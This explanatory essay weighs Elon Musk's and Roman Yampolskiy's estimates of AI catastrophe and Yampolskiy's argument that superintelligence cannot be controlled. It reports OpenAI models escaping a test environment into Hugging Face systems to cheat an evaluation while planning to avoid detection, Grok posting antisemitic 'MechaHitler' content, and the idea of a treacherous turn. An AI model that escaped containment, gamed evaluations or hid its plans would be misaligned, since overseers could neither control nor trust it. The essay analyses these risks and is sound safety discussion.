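# Elon Musk's 10–20% estimate of AI catastrophe and Roman Yampolskiy's near-certainty

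## The March 2024 exchange and what the figures measure

In March 2024, Elon Musk put the chance that AI will end humanity at about 10% or 20%, and added that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, responded in Business Insider that Musk's figure was too low. He put the chance at 99.999999% and thought the only way to avoid the catastrophe was never to build the most advanced kind of AI.

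Musk and Yampolskiy disagree about the size of the risk and about whether such a risk is worth taking. Someone could accept Musk's 10% and still think the risk far too high to take. Both disputes depend on what the percentages measure, and neither man spelled that out at the time.

Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In 2023 he signed an open letter urging a six-month pause in AI development. He later launched his own AI company, xAI (Fortune, 2023). Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, where he directs the Cyber Security Laboratory. He is best known for arguing, most fully in his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, that humans could not control an AI much more intelligent than themselves.

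### The remarks and the reply

Musk spoke at the Abundance Summit, a yearly gathering for business leaders under Singularity University, which advises executives on new technology. Peter Diamandis, the university's co-founder, interviewed him by video. The programme, Singularity University's *2024 Abundance Summit* (2024), dates the conversation to 19 March. "The Great AI Debate" was both the summit's theme and the title of a separate session, which is probably why some news reports say Musk spoke in a seminar of that name.

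Musk began by playing on the word "singularity" in the host's name, a term for the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes hard to foresee. According to the Observer (2024), he said the word was apt because after superintelligence arrives "it's very difficult to predict what will happen next". TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* quotes him as saying, "I think there's some chance that it will end humanity." He went on, "I probably agree with Geoff Hinton that it's about 10% or 20%", and added "or something like that". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had become a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, spoke at the same summit. Musk then said, "I think that the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario."

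Musk hedged his 10–20% estimate and credited it to someone else. He also did not explain how he had weighed the good scenario against the bad, as The News International's *Elon Musk issues fresh AI warning* (2024) pointed out on 1 April when it relayed the Business Insider story.

Business Insider had put Musk's remarks to Yampolskiy, who agreed that AI threatened humanity's existence but found Musk "a bit too conservative". "Actual p(doom) is much higher in my opinion," he said. Windows Central's *AI safety researcher warns there's a 99.999999% probability AI will end humanity* and TechRadar's report both give that figure only in the reporter's own words. Still, it fits how others have described his position. The podcaster Lex Fridman, introducing him that June, placed him at 99.99% with "many more nines".

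Yampolskiy then said he was not sure why Musk thought it "a good idea to pursue this technology anyway". He expected the reply that a less careful competitor would otherwise get there first, and said it makes no difference who wins because "uncontrolled superintelligence is equally bad, no matter who makes it come into existence". That conclusion follows if nobody can control such a system. But if a careful builder could control it and a careless one could not, it matters a great deal who builds it first, and Musk has a reason to compete.

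### What p(doom) is

The term Yampolskiy used, p(doom), means a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. For years it remained shorthand among forum members and AI researchers. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the modern field, began warning the public about AI.

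A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes something. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past superintelligences to count. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls the practice "pseudo-scientific" but explains it fairly. A p(doom) of 0.1 means that you think the event 10% likely. Musk and Yampolskiy could therefore look at the same evidence and arrive at different numbers without either having miscounted anything. Their numbers still commit them to specific odds that humanity will survive, which are 80–90% for Musk and one in 100 million for Yampolskiy.

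Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches humans across the full range of mental tasks, and superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. Yampolskiy made much the same distinction in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, and complained that people had started to say AGI when they meant superintelligence. Fridman did this in the same episode. He introduced Yampolskiy as a man who thinks AGI will almost certainly destroy civilization, then asked him for the probability that "super intelligent AI" would do so. The distinction matters especially for Yampolskiy's estimate because he also argued that existing systems, averaged over common human tasks, were already smarter than the average person. By that standard AGI already existed in 2024, but his near-certainty concerned superintelligence, which did not yet exist.

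### Extinction, takeover or something that "goes bad"

At the summit, Musk was estimating the chance that AI would end humanity. He has been vaguer elsewhere. In November 2023, in a public conversation with the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, he said that "the probability of it going bad is not 0%", as Fortune reported. In October 2024 he told an investment conference in Riyadh that there was some chance, perhaps 10 to 20 percent, "that it goes bad", according to The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*. He may well have meant extinction, since that same week he called AI "a significant existential threat" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, in Fortune). But AI could go badly without killing everyone. A careful forecaster would give that broader event a higher number than extinction, but Musk gave both the same number. Either he treats the two phrases as synonyms or his estimate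 is too rough to reflect the difference.

Press reports made it even less clear which event Musk was estimating. The News International reported his range as a one-in-five chance that AI would prove "an existential threat", which gives only the top of the range and refers to the threat of a catastrophe rather than the catastrophe itself. Windows Central wrote that he was talking about AI "taking over or even ending humanity", but the summit remarks it quoted mention only ending humanity. The takeover came from a separate interview, quoted in the same article, in which Musk recalled asking himself "will they take over?"

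Yampolskiy's figure is more ambiguous than Musk's. TechRadar defined p(doom) as the chance that AI "takes over the planet or does something to destroy us", and Windows Central also counted a takeover as doom. Yet both reported his 99.999999% as the probability that AI ends humanity. If AI ruled over living humans, that would count as doom under the definition but not under the headline.

Yampolskiy's list of bad outcomes is wider still. Fridman suggested that most undesirable futures would not involve death and asked whether extinction was really the main worry. "I think about a lot of things," Yampolskiy answered. He listed existential risk, where everyone is dead, and suffering risk, where everyone wishes they were dead. He added what he calls ikigai risk, after a Japanese word for the thing that makes a life worth living. In this scenario, machines do all the work better than people can,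 and people lose their sense of purpose. He also described a future in which humans, "like animals in a zoo", are safe and fed but decide nothing.

This makes it hard to read Yampolskiy's 99.999999% as the probability of extinction alone. If a superintelligence had a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping humans in the zoo, the probability of extinction could not exceed 99.9%. For it to reach 99.999999%, the zoo, the loss of purpose and every other future in which humans survive would together need a probability of no more than one in 100 million. Yampolskiy also maintains that people cannot predict what a smarter system will do, which is hard to reconcile with ruling out that it would keep us alive. The figure makes more sense as his confidence that humans will not stay both safe and in charge.

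Against that reading, he has sometimes given a figure specifically for human survival. Blurred Culture's *Summoning a Demon*, which summarises another interview, reports that he put the chance of a general superintelligence eventually doing something "incompatible with human survival" at roughly 99%, and that he kept suffering risk separate from that estimate. The figure may have fewer nines because it covers a narrower event, but one website's summary is weak evidence for this.

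### By when?

Neither man attached a time horizon to his figure in March 2024. The Observer reported that Musk told the summit AI would probably surpass human intelligence by 2030. That is a forecast of when the danger starts, and it leaves open how long one should wait before concluding that the danger has passed. TechRadar gave Hinton's own estimate as 10% within 20 years, but Musk adopted the number without the 20 years. Musk didn't mention a period until 2025, when he said "five to ten years" in an interview with Senator Ted Cruz.

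Yampolskiy knows that the probability depends on the timeframe. When Fridman asked him how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy civilization, he first asked, "What's the timeframe?" Fridman proposed a hundred years. Yampolskiy didn't give a percentage. He said the question amounted to asking whether people could write the most complex software ever made with no bugs on the first try and keep it bug-free for a century or more.

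Different time horizons could explain part of the gap between the two estimates. If the annual risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe in a single year given survival until then, stays constant at r, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. A 10% risk over ten years corresponds to an annual risk of about 1%, and a 20% risk to about 2.2%. Over a hundred years, those annual rates give total risks of 65% and 89%. Someone who says "10% or 20%" about the next decade may therefore be closer than it seems to someone who says "almost certainly" about the next century.

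The same calculation can also convert a risk over a century into an annual one. A risk of 99.999999% over a century means about 17% per year, or 84% per decade. Yampolskiy also said in 2024 that AI was 99.9% likely to eliminate humanity within a hundred years, which is about 50% per decade. The gap between 50% and 10% or 20% is a serious disagreement, but two people could disagree by that much without either thinking the other irrational.

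A constant annual risk is an artificial assumption, and there is no sign that either man makes it. Yampolskiy told Fridman that defenders could "keep up for a while" but not indefinitely, so he expects the risk to grow as the systems improve. If most of the danger instead falls in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence, and humanity is largely safe if it survives them, then the length of the horizon hardly matters and the arithmetic explains little of the gap between the two men's estimates. The arithmetic does show that a p(doom) without a date is incomplete, and more so the longer the speaker expects the danger to last.

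### If superintelligence gets built

Yampolskiy's figure is a conditional estimate. He told Fridman that if people build general superintelligences, he sees no way for things to end well for humanity in the long run, and he continued, "The only way to win this game is not to play it." Windows Central reported the same condition in March, writing that he thinks the only way to prevent this outcome is not to build superintelligence. The headlines left out this condition. TechRadar wrote that he believes the end of humanity is "pretty much guaranteed to happen", and Windows Central's headline referred to "inevitable doom".

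Leaving out the "if" makes nonsense of his advice. Someone who thought extinction certain whatever people did would have no reason to urge them to stop. The overall probability of doom has two parts:

P(doom) = P(doom | superintelligence) × P(superintelligence) + P(doom | no superintelligence) × P(no superintelligence)

Yampolskiy's 99.999999% is P(doom | superintelligence), the probability of doom given superintelligence. It still has to be multiplied by the probability that superintelligence gets built. If he thought there was an even chance that the world would hold back from building it, and if weaker AI posed no comparable danger, his overall p(doom) would be about 50%.

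Musk's estimate is also conditional, at least grammatically, but his wording, "when you have the advent of super intelligence", presumes that superintelligence will arrive, and he expected it within about six years. The condition makes almost no difference to someone who regards superintelligence as inevitable. If its arrival has a probability of 95%, 10% or 20% becomes 9.5% or 19%, a change well within the imprecision of Musk's "or something like that".

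The two published figures are therefore comparable if both describe what happens once superintelligence exists. Applying that condition to both does not narrow the gap between them. Yampolskiy also believes that people can still decide not to build superintelligence, while Musk talks as though that decision is no longer open. Neither percentage measures this difference.

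## Musk's estimate and his case for building AI anyway

Musk took his 10–20% estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, and neither man calculated it. In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, Hinton said he personally put the existential risk above 50%. He quoted 10–20% to allow for the opinions of people who thought the risk was smaller.

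It was reasonable for Hinton to move his estimate towards those of well-informed people who disagreed with him. But the resulting figure summarizes expert opinion as he saw it, and Musk adds no new evidence by repeating it. Citing the two men as independent sources therefore counts one estimate twice. Hinton gave this explanation three months after Musk had cited him, so Musk may not have known that the figure was a compromise.

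Hinton has also used the range for more than one event. In December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4 that it was the chance of human extinction within 30 years. In a later CBS interview, which Fox 5 NY's *'Godfather of AI' issues 'dire' warning about future of humanity* summarises, he gave it as the risk that AI takes control from humans. A year after the BBC interview he said he was "probably more worried" than when he left Google in 2023, because AI had progressed faster than he expected (Fortune, 2025).

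### Musk's figure since March 2024

Musk has kept roughly the same estimate, but his tone has changed. In Riyadh in October 2024, he first said that AI was "most likely going to be great", and described the 10–20% as a "sub chance". Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that xAI was then reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion. On Joe Rogan's podcast in early 2025, Musk spoke of "only a 20% chance of annihilation". That July, presenting xAI's Grok 4, he again predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity. He added that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", according to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*.

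In a July 2026 interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, Musk said that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). Minton Beddoes reminded him of his 10–20% estimate, said he now seemed very relaxed, and asked whether he had changed his view. Musk answered that the risk was "not zero" but that he had decided "to look on the bright side", since he saw no way to stop AI's momentum. Even if a stop button existed, he added, perhaps "we probably shouldn't press it", since he expected AI to bring "incredible abundance for all".

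She suggested that he now thought AI inevitable and was going along for the ride. "Yes, pretty much," he said. "Let's enjoy the ride is my philosophy at this point." She asked again whether he still put the chance of human extinction at 10–20%. He replied that in the long run we are all dead, and talked about the heat death of the universe.

Minton Beddoes objected that ten years is not very long, and asked whether Musk would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10–20% chance of blowing up and killing him. The transcript gives his answer as "Yes, but you can't do anything about it". It then attributes to her a passage about minimising the chance of a bad outcome, but that passage must be Musk's, because the speaker goes on to recall creating OpenAI. 赵's Chinese press report of the interview, *马斯克最新访谈*, also says that Musk answered yes, and that he said all we can do is make the bad outcome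 less likely. It omits "you can't do anything about it", which may have been an interjection by Minton Beddoes.

The transcript's publisher says in its summary that Musk "maintained" the 10–20% estimate, but in the exchange itself he gave no number beyond "not zero". He gave a number again on 23 September 2026, in an interview with the state broadcaster China Media Group. *央视财经专访埃隆·马斯克，完整视频来了！* (陈, 2026) reports in Chinese that he said he would concentrate on the optimistic outlook, which had a 90% probability, but that nobody should ignore the 10% risk of being "replaced" (被替代). That word could refer to extinction, losing control or only losing jobs. Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026), a Russian report of the same interview, describes the 10% more broadly as the negative scenario.

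Musk's estimate does not appear to have changed in response to evidence. He told an American audience that AI was very dangerous and that the risk might grow exponentially, then eight days later gave China Media Group the low end of his old range. The figure is better read as shorthand for "probably fine, but seriously dangerous" than as an estimate he updates.

Musk thinks humans will probably not be in charge by 2036 and still expects things to go well, so he must expect people to live well under machines they don't control. If doom means that humans lose either safety or control, the reading that best fits Yampolskiy's figure, then Musk's p(doom) is above 50%. Much of the gap between their figures comes from Musk's belief that an AI beyond human control would probably treat people well.

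### Abundance, and why Musk thinks nobody can stop AI

Musk's main reason for optimism is economic. A person works perhaps 40 or 50 hours a week for about 40 years, he told China Media Group, while a robot can work all 168 hours of the week from the day it leaves the factory. Output has always depended on the number of people available to work, and robots would remove that limit. He predicted at least a billion humanoid robots within ten years, which would look after elderly parents and tutor children one to one. He also predicted so much production that money would lose most of its meaning. If he is even partly right, forgoing superintelligence would leave billions of people in avoidable poverty and drudgery.

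The risk isn't worth taking just because abundance is the most likely outcome. A drug that cures nine patients in ten and kills the tenth will probably cure a given patient, but whether to take it depends on how bad the illness is and what other treatments exist.

He also argues that nobody can stop AI. More than 1,000 people signed the 2023 pause letter alongside him, as Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) reported, but the labs kept developing AI. Years earlier, he had helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He told The Economist that OpenAI, and then Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, had only sped AI up, "which wasn't really my intention". He concluded that you could be sad about it "or join the club".

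Much of the industry agrees that no company can stop on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market depended on the AI story, and that labs and policymakers feared a slowdown by American labs alone would hand the lead to China. In this prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone slowed down.

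But players can escape a prisoner's dilemma by making an agreement they can enforce. According to Fortune (2026), the labs wanted such an agreement that summer, with government-backed rules that would bind every company at once and a way to verify a slowdown. Musk told China Media Group that neither the United States nor China could regulate AI safety alone and suggested a joint working group. If he thinks the two governments could agree on rules for AI, he needs a further argument for why they could not agree to slow it down. Such an agreement may be unlikely, but its chances depend on politics, including the decisions of people like Musk.

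If nobody can stop AI, as Musk argues, it also makes no difference whether he is right that the good scenario outweighs the bad, and people can only reduce the risk. He defended taking the risk only once in the interview, in the stop-button remark, which he qualified with "at times", "perhaps" and "probably". The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that looking on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests", since SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, and Tesla are building the software and the robots. His interest in the conclusion doesn't refute it, but it is a reason to ask for more argument than he has given.

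### Raising an honest AI

Musk proposes to reduce the risk by building an AI that cares above all about the truth. At the March 2024 summit, he compared building AGI to raising a child with godlike intelligence and said developers should never force it to lie. His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew because it has orders both to take them to their destination and to hide the purpose of the trip. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said an AI trying to understand the universe would want to keep humanity around because humans are more interesting than empty planets.

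The part about lying is the stronger half of the argument. If developers train a system to say pleasing things that it has reason to think false, they teach it to deceive. They can then no longer learn its plans by asking, whereas an honest superintelligence would at least tell people what it was about to do.

However, an AI's honesty doesn't determine its goals. The AI could understand human values perfectly and be indifferent to them. Curiosity is little protection either, since a biologist can find mice fascinating and still dissect them. Developers also don't reliably get the character they aim for. Hetzner reported that the day before Musk presented Grok 4, Grok had attacked Jews on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI staff had to delete the posts. Grok was far weaker than a superintelligence, and its makers could still correct it afterwards.

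### Rival labs as inspectors, and "Dario is right"

Musk's most practical proposal is that competing labs should examine each other's models before release. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the plan he gave The Economist, in which the leading companies would hold a call every few weeks about safety problems and each would get a week or two of early access to the others' new models. Government would step in only if a company failed to deal with a problem a rival had flagged. Musk doubted that officials who don't work on frontier AI could judge whether a model was fit for release, but said "competitors can keep each other honest".

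Musk gave details of the plan on 15 September 2026 at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of a technology podcast. International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and leading Chinese developers among the companies he wanted to take part. According to 李, in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, which includes a partial transcript, Musk said that a company cannot grade its own homework because it will always miss something. Each lab would run its own safety tests on the others' models, and logs would reveal any attempt to steal a rival's technology. He compared the scheme to film age ratings, which the studios set up themselves under threat of government censorship. He said it could start at once, without a United Nations meeting.

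The plan has merit because rivals have expertise that regulators often lack and a commercial motive to find faults. But members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety body, don't show each other unreleased models, and Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that xAI was not a member.

A check just before release may also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. This happened during OpenAI's own testing, before competitors would have examined the models. Musk told the summit that the agents' recorded reasoning showed them planning to avoid detection, and that any sufficiently smart model seems to try to escape its limits. A model that can hide its plans from its developer may also be able to hide them from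 a competitor that has two weeks to examine it.

Three days before the summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He wanted longer gaps between big advances in capability, to give developers time to evaluate each model, and he wanted independent evaluators inside the labs. Musk reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right". *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) and *'Dario is right'* (Bates, 2026) both then presented him as a supporter of the slowdown.

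Musk says he meant only that AI was now very dangerous. At the summit, the host asked whether he thought Amodei was right about the danger or about the remedy. In 李's transcript, Musk answers that he had perhaps said more than he should have, and that he had tried to clarify the remark on X, but far fewer people noticed the clarification. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) likewise reports that he accepted Amodei's warning but not the whole plan for slowing down and regulating AI. His position in September was therefore close to his position in July. He was more alarmed but still preferred checks to delay.

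The two Chinese reports differ on who said during the session that AI companies warn of a 10% chance of destroying humanity while asking investors how many shares they want. 李's transcript attributes the remark to the host, and 澎湃新闻 attributes it to Musk. If Musk said it, it also applies to him, since he had taken SpaceX, which included xAI, public that summer.

### Does it matter who builds it?

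If Yampolskiy is right that it makes no difference who wins the race, better upbringing and friendly inspections are beside the point too.

Musk could reply that Yampolskiy is assuming what he needs to prove. Suppose there is a probability q that superintelligence can be controlled, or at least made benevolent. If it can, a careful developer succeeds with probability a and a careless one with probability b. The chance of success is then q × (a − b) higher if the careful developer builds superintelligence first. If q were 50%, a 90% and b 60%, the gain would be 15 percentage points, which is a large benefit when everyone's life is at stake. Yampolskiy's answer depends on q being practically zero.

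This reply justifies trying to win only for a developer who is more careful than the others and has a chance of being first. It is doubtful that Musk meets either condition. He told China Media Group that Grok 4.7 was weaker than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and that xAI would catch up with the leaders in 2027. Until then, xAI may affect the race mainly by putting pressure on the companies in front, which is how he says OpenAI and Anthropic accelerated AI.

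### What a 20% risk would have to buy

A simple calculation shows how valuable the good scenario must be for Musk to be right that it outweighs the bad one. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a future without superintelligence has a value of 1, and the good future with superintelligence has a value of V. If the risk of extinction is p, building superintelligence has an expected value of (1 − p) × V, which is greater than 1 only if V is greater than 1/(1 − p).

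| Risk of extinction | The good future must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 99.999999% | 100 million |

At Musk's 20%, the top of his range, the good future has to be only a quarter better than a future without superintelligence to justify the risk. Many people would think a world without poverty or disease is at least that much better. At 99.9%, Yampolskiy's figure for the next hundred years, the good future would have to be a thousand times as good. By this test, each man's advice follows from his own estimate.

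The test assumes that the choice is between building now and never building. Suppose instead that humanity could wait and build at a lower risk, r, while keeping only a fraction, d, of the good future's value. Building now is then better only if 1 − p is greater than (1 − r) × d. V cancels out, so however wonderful abundance would be, its value is no reason to accept a higher risk to have it sooner. If waiting would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, it is worthwhile as long as it loses less than about 11% of the good future's value. At a loss of 1% per year, a delay of eleven years would still be worthwhile. Musk could argue that delay is impossible or wouldn't make AI any safer, but "the good outweighs the bad" is not a reason to build now rather than wait.

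In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk higher consumption could justify. In his basic example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use, and society chooses when to stop using it. The best time to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should use AI for about 40 years, making people some 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If well-being instead levels off as people get rich, on a curve that economists often use, society should stop after four or five years, with consumption up by a little over half and a total risk of about 4%.

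On that second curve, using Jones's figure for the value people now place on a year of life, even unlimited consumption would be worth only about 1.17 on the scale above. The highest acceptable risk would then be 14%, so the gamble would be acceptable at Musk's 10% but not at his 20%. Musk's description of abundance fits this curve best. He told China Media Group that robots would produce more than people could want to consume, which means at some point more goods stop making anyone better off.

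Longer life is a better argument for taking the risk than more goods. Jones finds that the acceptable risk rises sharply, to around a quarter, if AI also greatly reduces death rates, because people are then risking years of life to gain years of life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only the interests of people alive today, who will all die fairly soon without a radical advance in medicine, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. If people have about 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence that ended ageing would give them about 1,400, then V is 35 and the gamble is worth taking at any risk below about 97%.

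Musk's 20% is well below the 97% break-even point and Yampolskiy's 99.9% is above it, but that threshold only compares building AI with never building it. In many of Bostrom's models that allow for safety research to reduce the risk over time, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The result also depends on leaving out future generations. If their lives count too, a delay of some decades would lose only a small part of the total value at stake, while extinction would lose all of it.

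Surgeons ask their patients before operating, but almost nobody has agreed to the risk from AI. With more than eight billion people alive, a 20% risk means over 1.6 billion expected deaths. Someone content with life as it is, for whom the good future would be worth only 1.1 times their present life, loses by this gamble even if the average person gains. In an expected-value calculation, other people's gains can outweigh that loss. If people have a right not to have others gamble with their lives, those gains aren't enough, and some legitimate collective decision would have to come first. Bostrom's side can fairly reply that nobody has consented to dying of old age while others hold back a cure, but this supports putting the choice to the public at least as much as leaving it to a few companies.

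This is also why Musk's answer about the rocket settles little. A passenger who boards a dangerous rocket chooses to risk only their own life. At the All-In Summit, Musk said SpaceX would make one more Starship test flight before trying to catch the returning ship at the launch tower, because the ship might break up over land and drop debris on people on the ground.

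## Yampolskiy's argument that superintelligence cannot be controlled

Musk's case for competing assumes that a careful developer has some chance of keeping a superintelligence safe. Yampolskiy once assumed so too. As a doctoral student he worked on online casino security, where the worry was that poker bots might collude against human players, and in 2011 he proposed that engineers should prove mathematically that an AI is safe. He began to doubt that anyone could do this after almost a decade of research, according to Vukovic (2026), in *Najveći izum može postati naša konačna zamjena*, a Croatian article about Yampolskiy's conversation with the podcaster Nate Hagens. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that control is impossible, and at the end he thanks Musk for helping to fund his safety research.

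Yampolskiy's uncontrollability thesis is that humans cannot keep a superintelligence both safe and under their direction indefinitely. Computer scientists normally check that a problem has a solution before working on it, and he complains in the paper that researchers had not done this for the control problem. He concludes that it has no solution, and that more money or time would therefore not help people find a safe design.

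### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car takes the order almost literally and stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives on to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it drives to the gym without waiting for an order, because it believes the passenger could do with a workout.

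Explicit control is unsafe because people give careless, ambiguous and sometimes malicious orders. Yampolskiy also offers a proof, modelled on the liar paradox, that such control is impossible. If someone orders the AI to "Disobey!", it breaks the order whatever it does, because it can obey only by disobeying. The proof is logically sound but shows very little, and the example of the car stopped on the highway is a better argument. No soldier could follow the order to disobey either, and a car that responded to it with an error message would endanger nobody.

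Delegated control has the opposite fault, since the machine makes the decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, once suggested an AI that would do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people would not be us. If their values differed from ours, the AI would serve somebody else, and if their values were the same, he sees little use in consulting them. The last point is weak, because a doctor can share a patient's wish to get well and still know much more about how to do it.

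Implicit and aligned control fall in between, and Yampolskiy thinks they guarantee neither safety nor control. "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both," he writes. But a passenger whose car drives on to a rest stop has given up very little. Yampolskiy shows at most that nobody can have both complete safety and complete control "with 100% certainty", his standard, not that every compromise is intolerable. He even allows that a system that gives up some capability for some control "can still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

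He also rejects merging people with machines, an idea Fridman associated with Musk, because the machine half would keep improving while the brain stayed the same, until the human was only a bottleneck.

### Explaining, predicting and verifying

Any compromise requires people to know what they are trusting. Yampolskiy argues that they could not know this about a superintelligence, because they could not fully explain it, predict it or verify that it was safe.

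Developers don't write a modern AI line by line. They set up a network, feed it data and computing power, and then study the result as if it were an alien plant, Yampolskiy told the Lex Fridman Podcast. A full explanation of what the AI does would have to cover trillions of connections, more than anyone could take in, and any shorter explanation leaves something out. So no explanation can be both completely accurate and completely understandable. That is true, but people safely rely on many things they only partly understand. Yampolskiy accepts that partial explanations can be very useful, though he warns that a clever system could use them to deceive people.

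Yampolskiy argues by contradiction that no one can predict every decision of a superintelligence. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But results may still be predictable. He gives the example of chess, where he can't say which moves a stronger program will play but can say that it will beat him. By the same reasoning, if developers could give a superintelligence a lasting concern for people, they could expect people to do well without foreseeing how. It would be hard to give it that concern and to know that they had succeeded.

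Verification means proving that a system does what its designers intended. Engineers can verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, but Yampolskiy says nobody knows how to verify software that keeps learning and rewriting its own code, or how to prove anything about the physical world, such as whether a person is happy. The verification tool is also software, so it needs to be verified too. Tests can't replace proof, because they can catch a system lying but can't establish that it never will. A system might behave well while it is weak and change once it is strong, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

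Yampolskiy's argument is strongest on verification. He brought up *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal by Bengio and other leading researchers for building AI with formal safety guarantees, and told Fridman that it was wonderful research but would not permanently solve the problem. He said such work could reach 99.9% and get closer to 100% with exponentially more resources, but never get there.

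### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy thinks that even a 99.9% assurance of safety would not last. He compares lasting control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In an April 2026 interview on the podcast Triggernometry, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said that such a system would have to make no mistakes, no matter who released it or how they changed it, because a single mistake "could be the last one". Human extinction could not be remedied the way a bank remedies an ordinary security failure by issuing a new credit card.

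Yampolskiy asked Fridman to consider a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, or about three billion billion decisions in total. If each one carried the same independent chance of a fatal error, that chance would have to be below roughly one in 4.6 billion billion for humanity to have better than even odds of surviving.

A system's decisions don't each carry the same independent chance of catastrophe. Most errors do limited harm, and a system with sound goals would try to correct its own, while one with bad goals could be fatal within days, however few errors it made. The total risk depends on how the annual risk changes over time. If the annual risk stays above some fixed level greater than zero, catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain, as Yampolskiy says, but this doesn't follow if the risk falls fast enough. For example, a risk of 2% in the first year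 that halved every ten years would add up to only about 26%, even over an unlimited future.

Yampolskiy expects the risk to rise. He told Fridman that ten times the computing power produces a better model, but giving a safety organisation ten times the money doesn't produce ten times the safety. He says that a typical safety paper offers a toy solution and uncovers ten new problems. AI companies hope that AI will do the safety research, but he answers that people would first need an AI they could trust. This is a serious problem, but it may be solvable, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

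Fridman objected that capabilities grow step by step, so small disasters would come before large ones and give engineers and governments time to react. Yampolskiy replied that a model might pass human level two months into a nine-month training run, long before anyone tested it. He also expects small accidents to work like vaccines, making people less alarmed by the danger. If 12 people died, the rest would see that they were still here and carry on. Whether "one failure can be final" describes the danger realistically depends heavily on which of them is right.

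### How many nines?

Reports of Yampolskiy's probability of doom range from 99.9% to 99.999999%, the figure reported in March 2024. Doom Debates' *Debate with Roman Yampolskiy* (2024) put him at 99.999% that September, against 50% for his opponent, Liron Shapira. The headline of VladTV's *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy* gave 99.9% in June 2026. Business Insider had attributed a figure of 99.9% within a hundred years to his interview with Fridman, but in the transcript he gives no percentage for doom and uses "99.9" only when discussing verification. Info-Tech Research Group, which also interviewed him, reports only that AI "could" cause extinction in the next century.

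These numbers come from reporters, hosts and headline writers, and Yampolskiy does not derive any of them from his impossibility results. They also differ more than they seem to, since the chance of survival is 100,000 times higher at 99.9% than at 99.999999%. But if each figure covers a century and the risk is constant, the implied annual risks are fairly close.

| Estimate | Risk over a century | Constant annual risk |
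|---|---|---|
| Musk's 10%, if it covers each decade | 65% | 1.0% |
| Musk's 20%, if it covers each decade | 89% | 2.2% |
| Yampolskiy, three nines | 99.9% | 6.7% |
| Yampolskiy, five nines | 99.999% | 10.9% |
| Yampolskiy, eight nines | 99.999999% | 16.8% |

These assumptions are only illustrative, and neither man has endorsed them. Under them, the top of Musk's range and the lowest of these figures for Yampolskiy differ by a factor of three in annual risk. A steady risk of 20% per decade would add up to 99.9% after about 310 years and 99.999999% after about 830, so a difference in time horizon alone could explain much of the gap.

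### From "no guarantee" to "almost certain doom"

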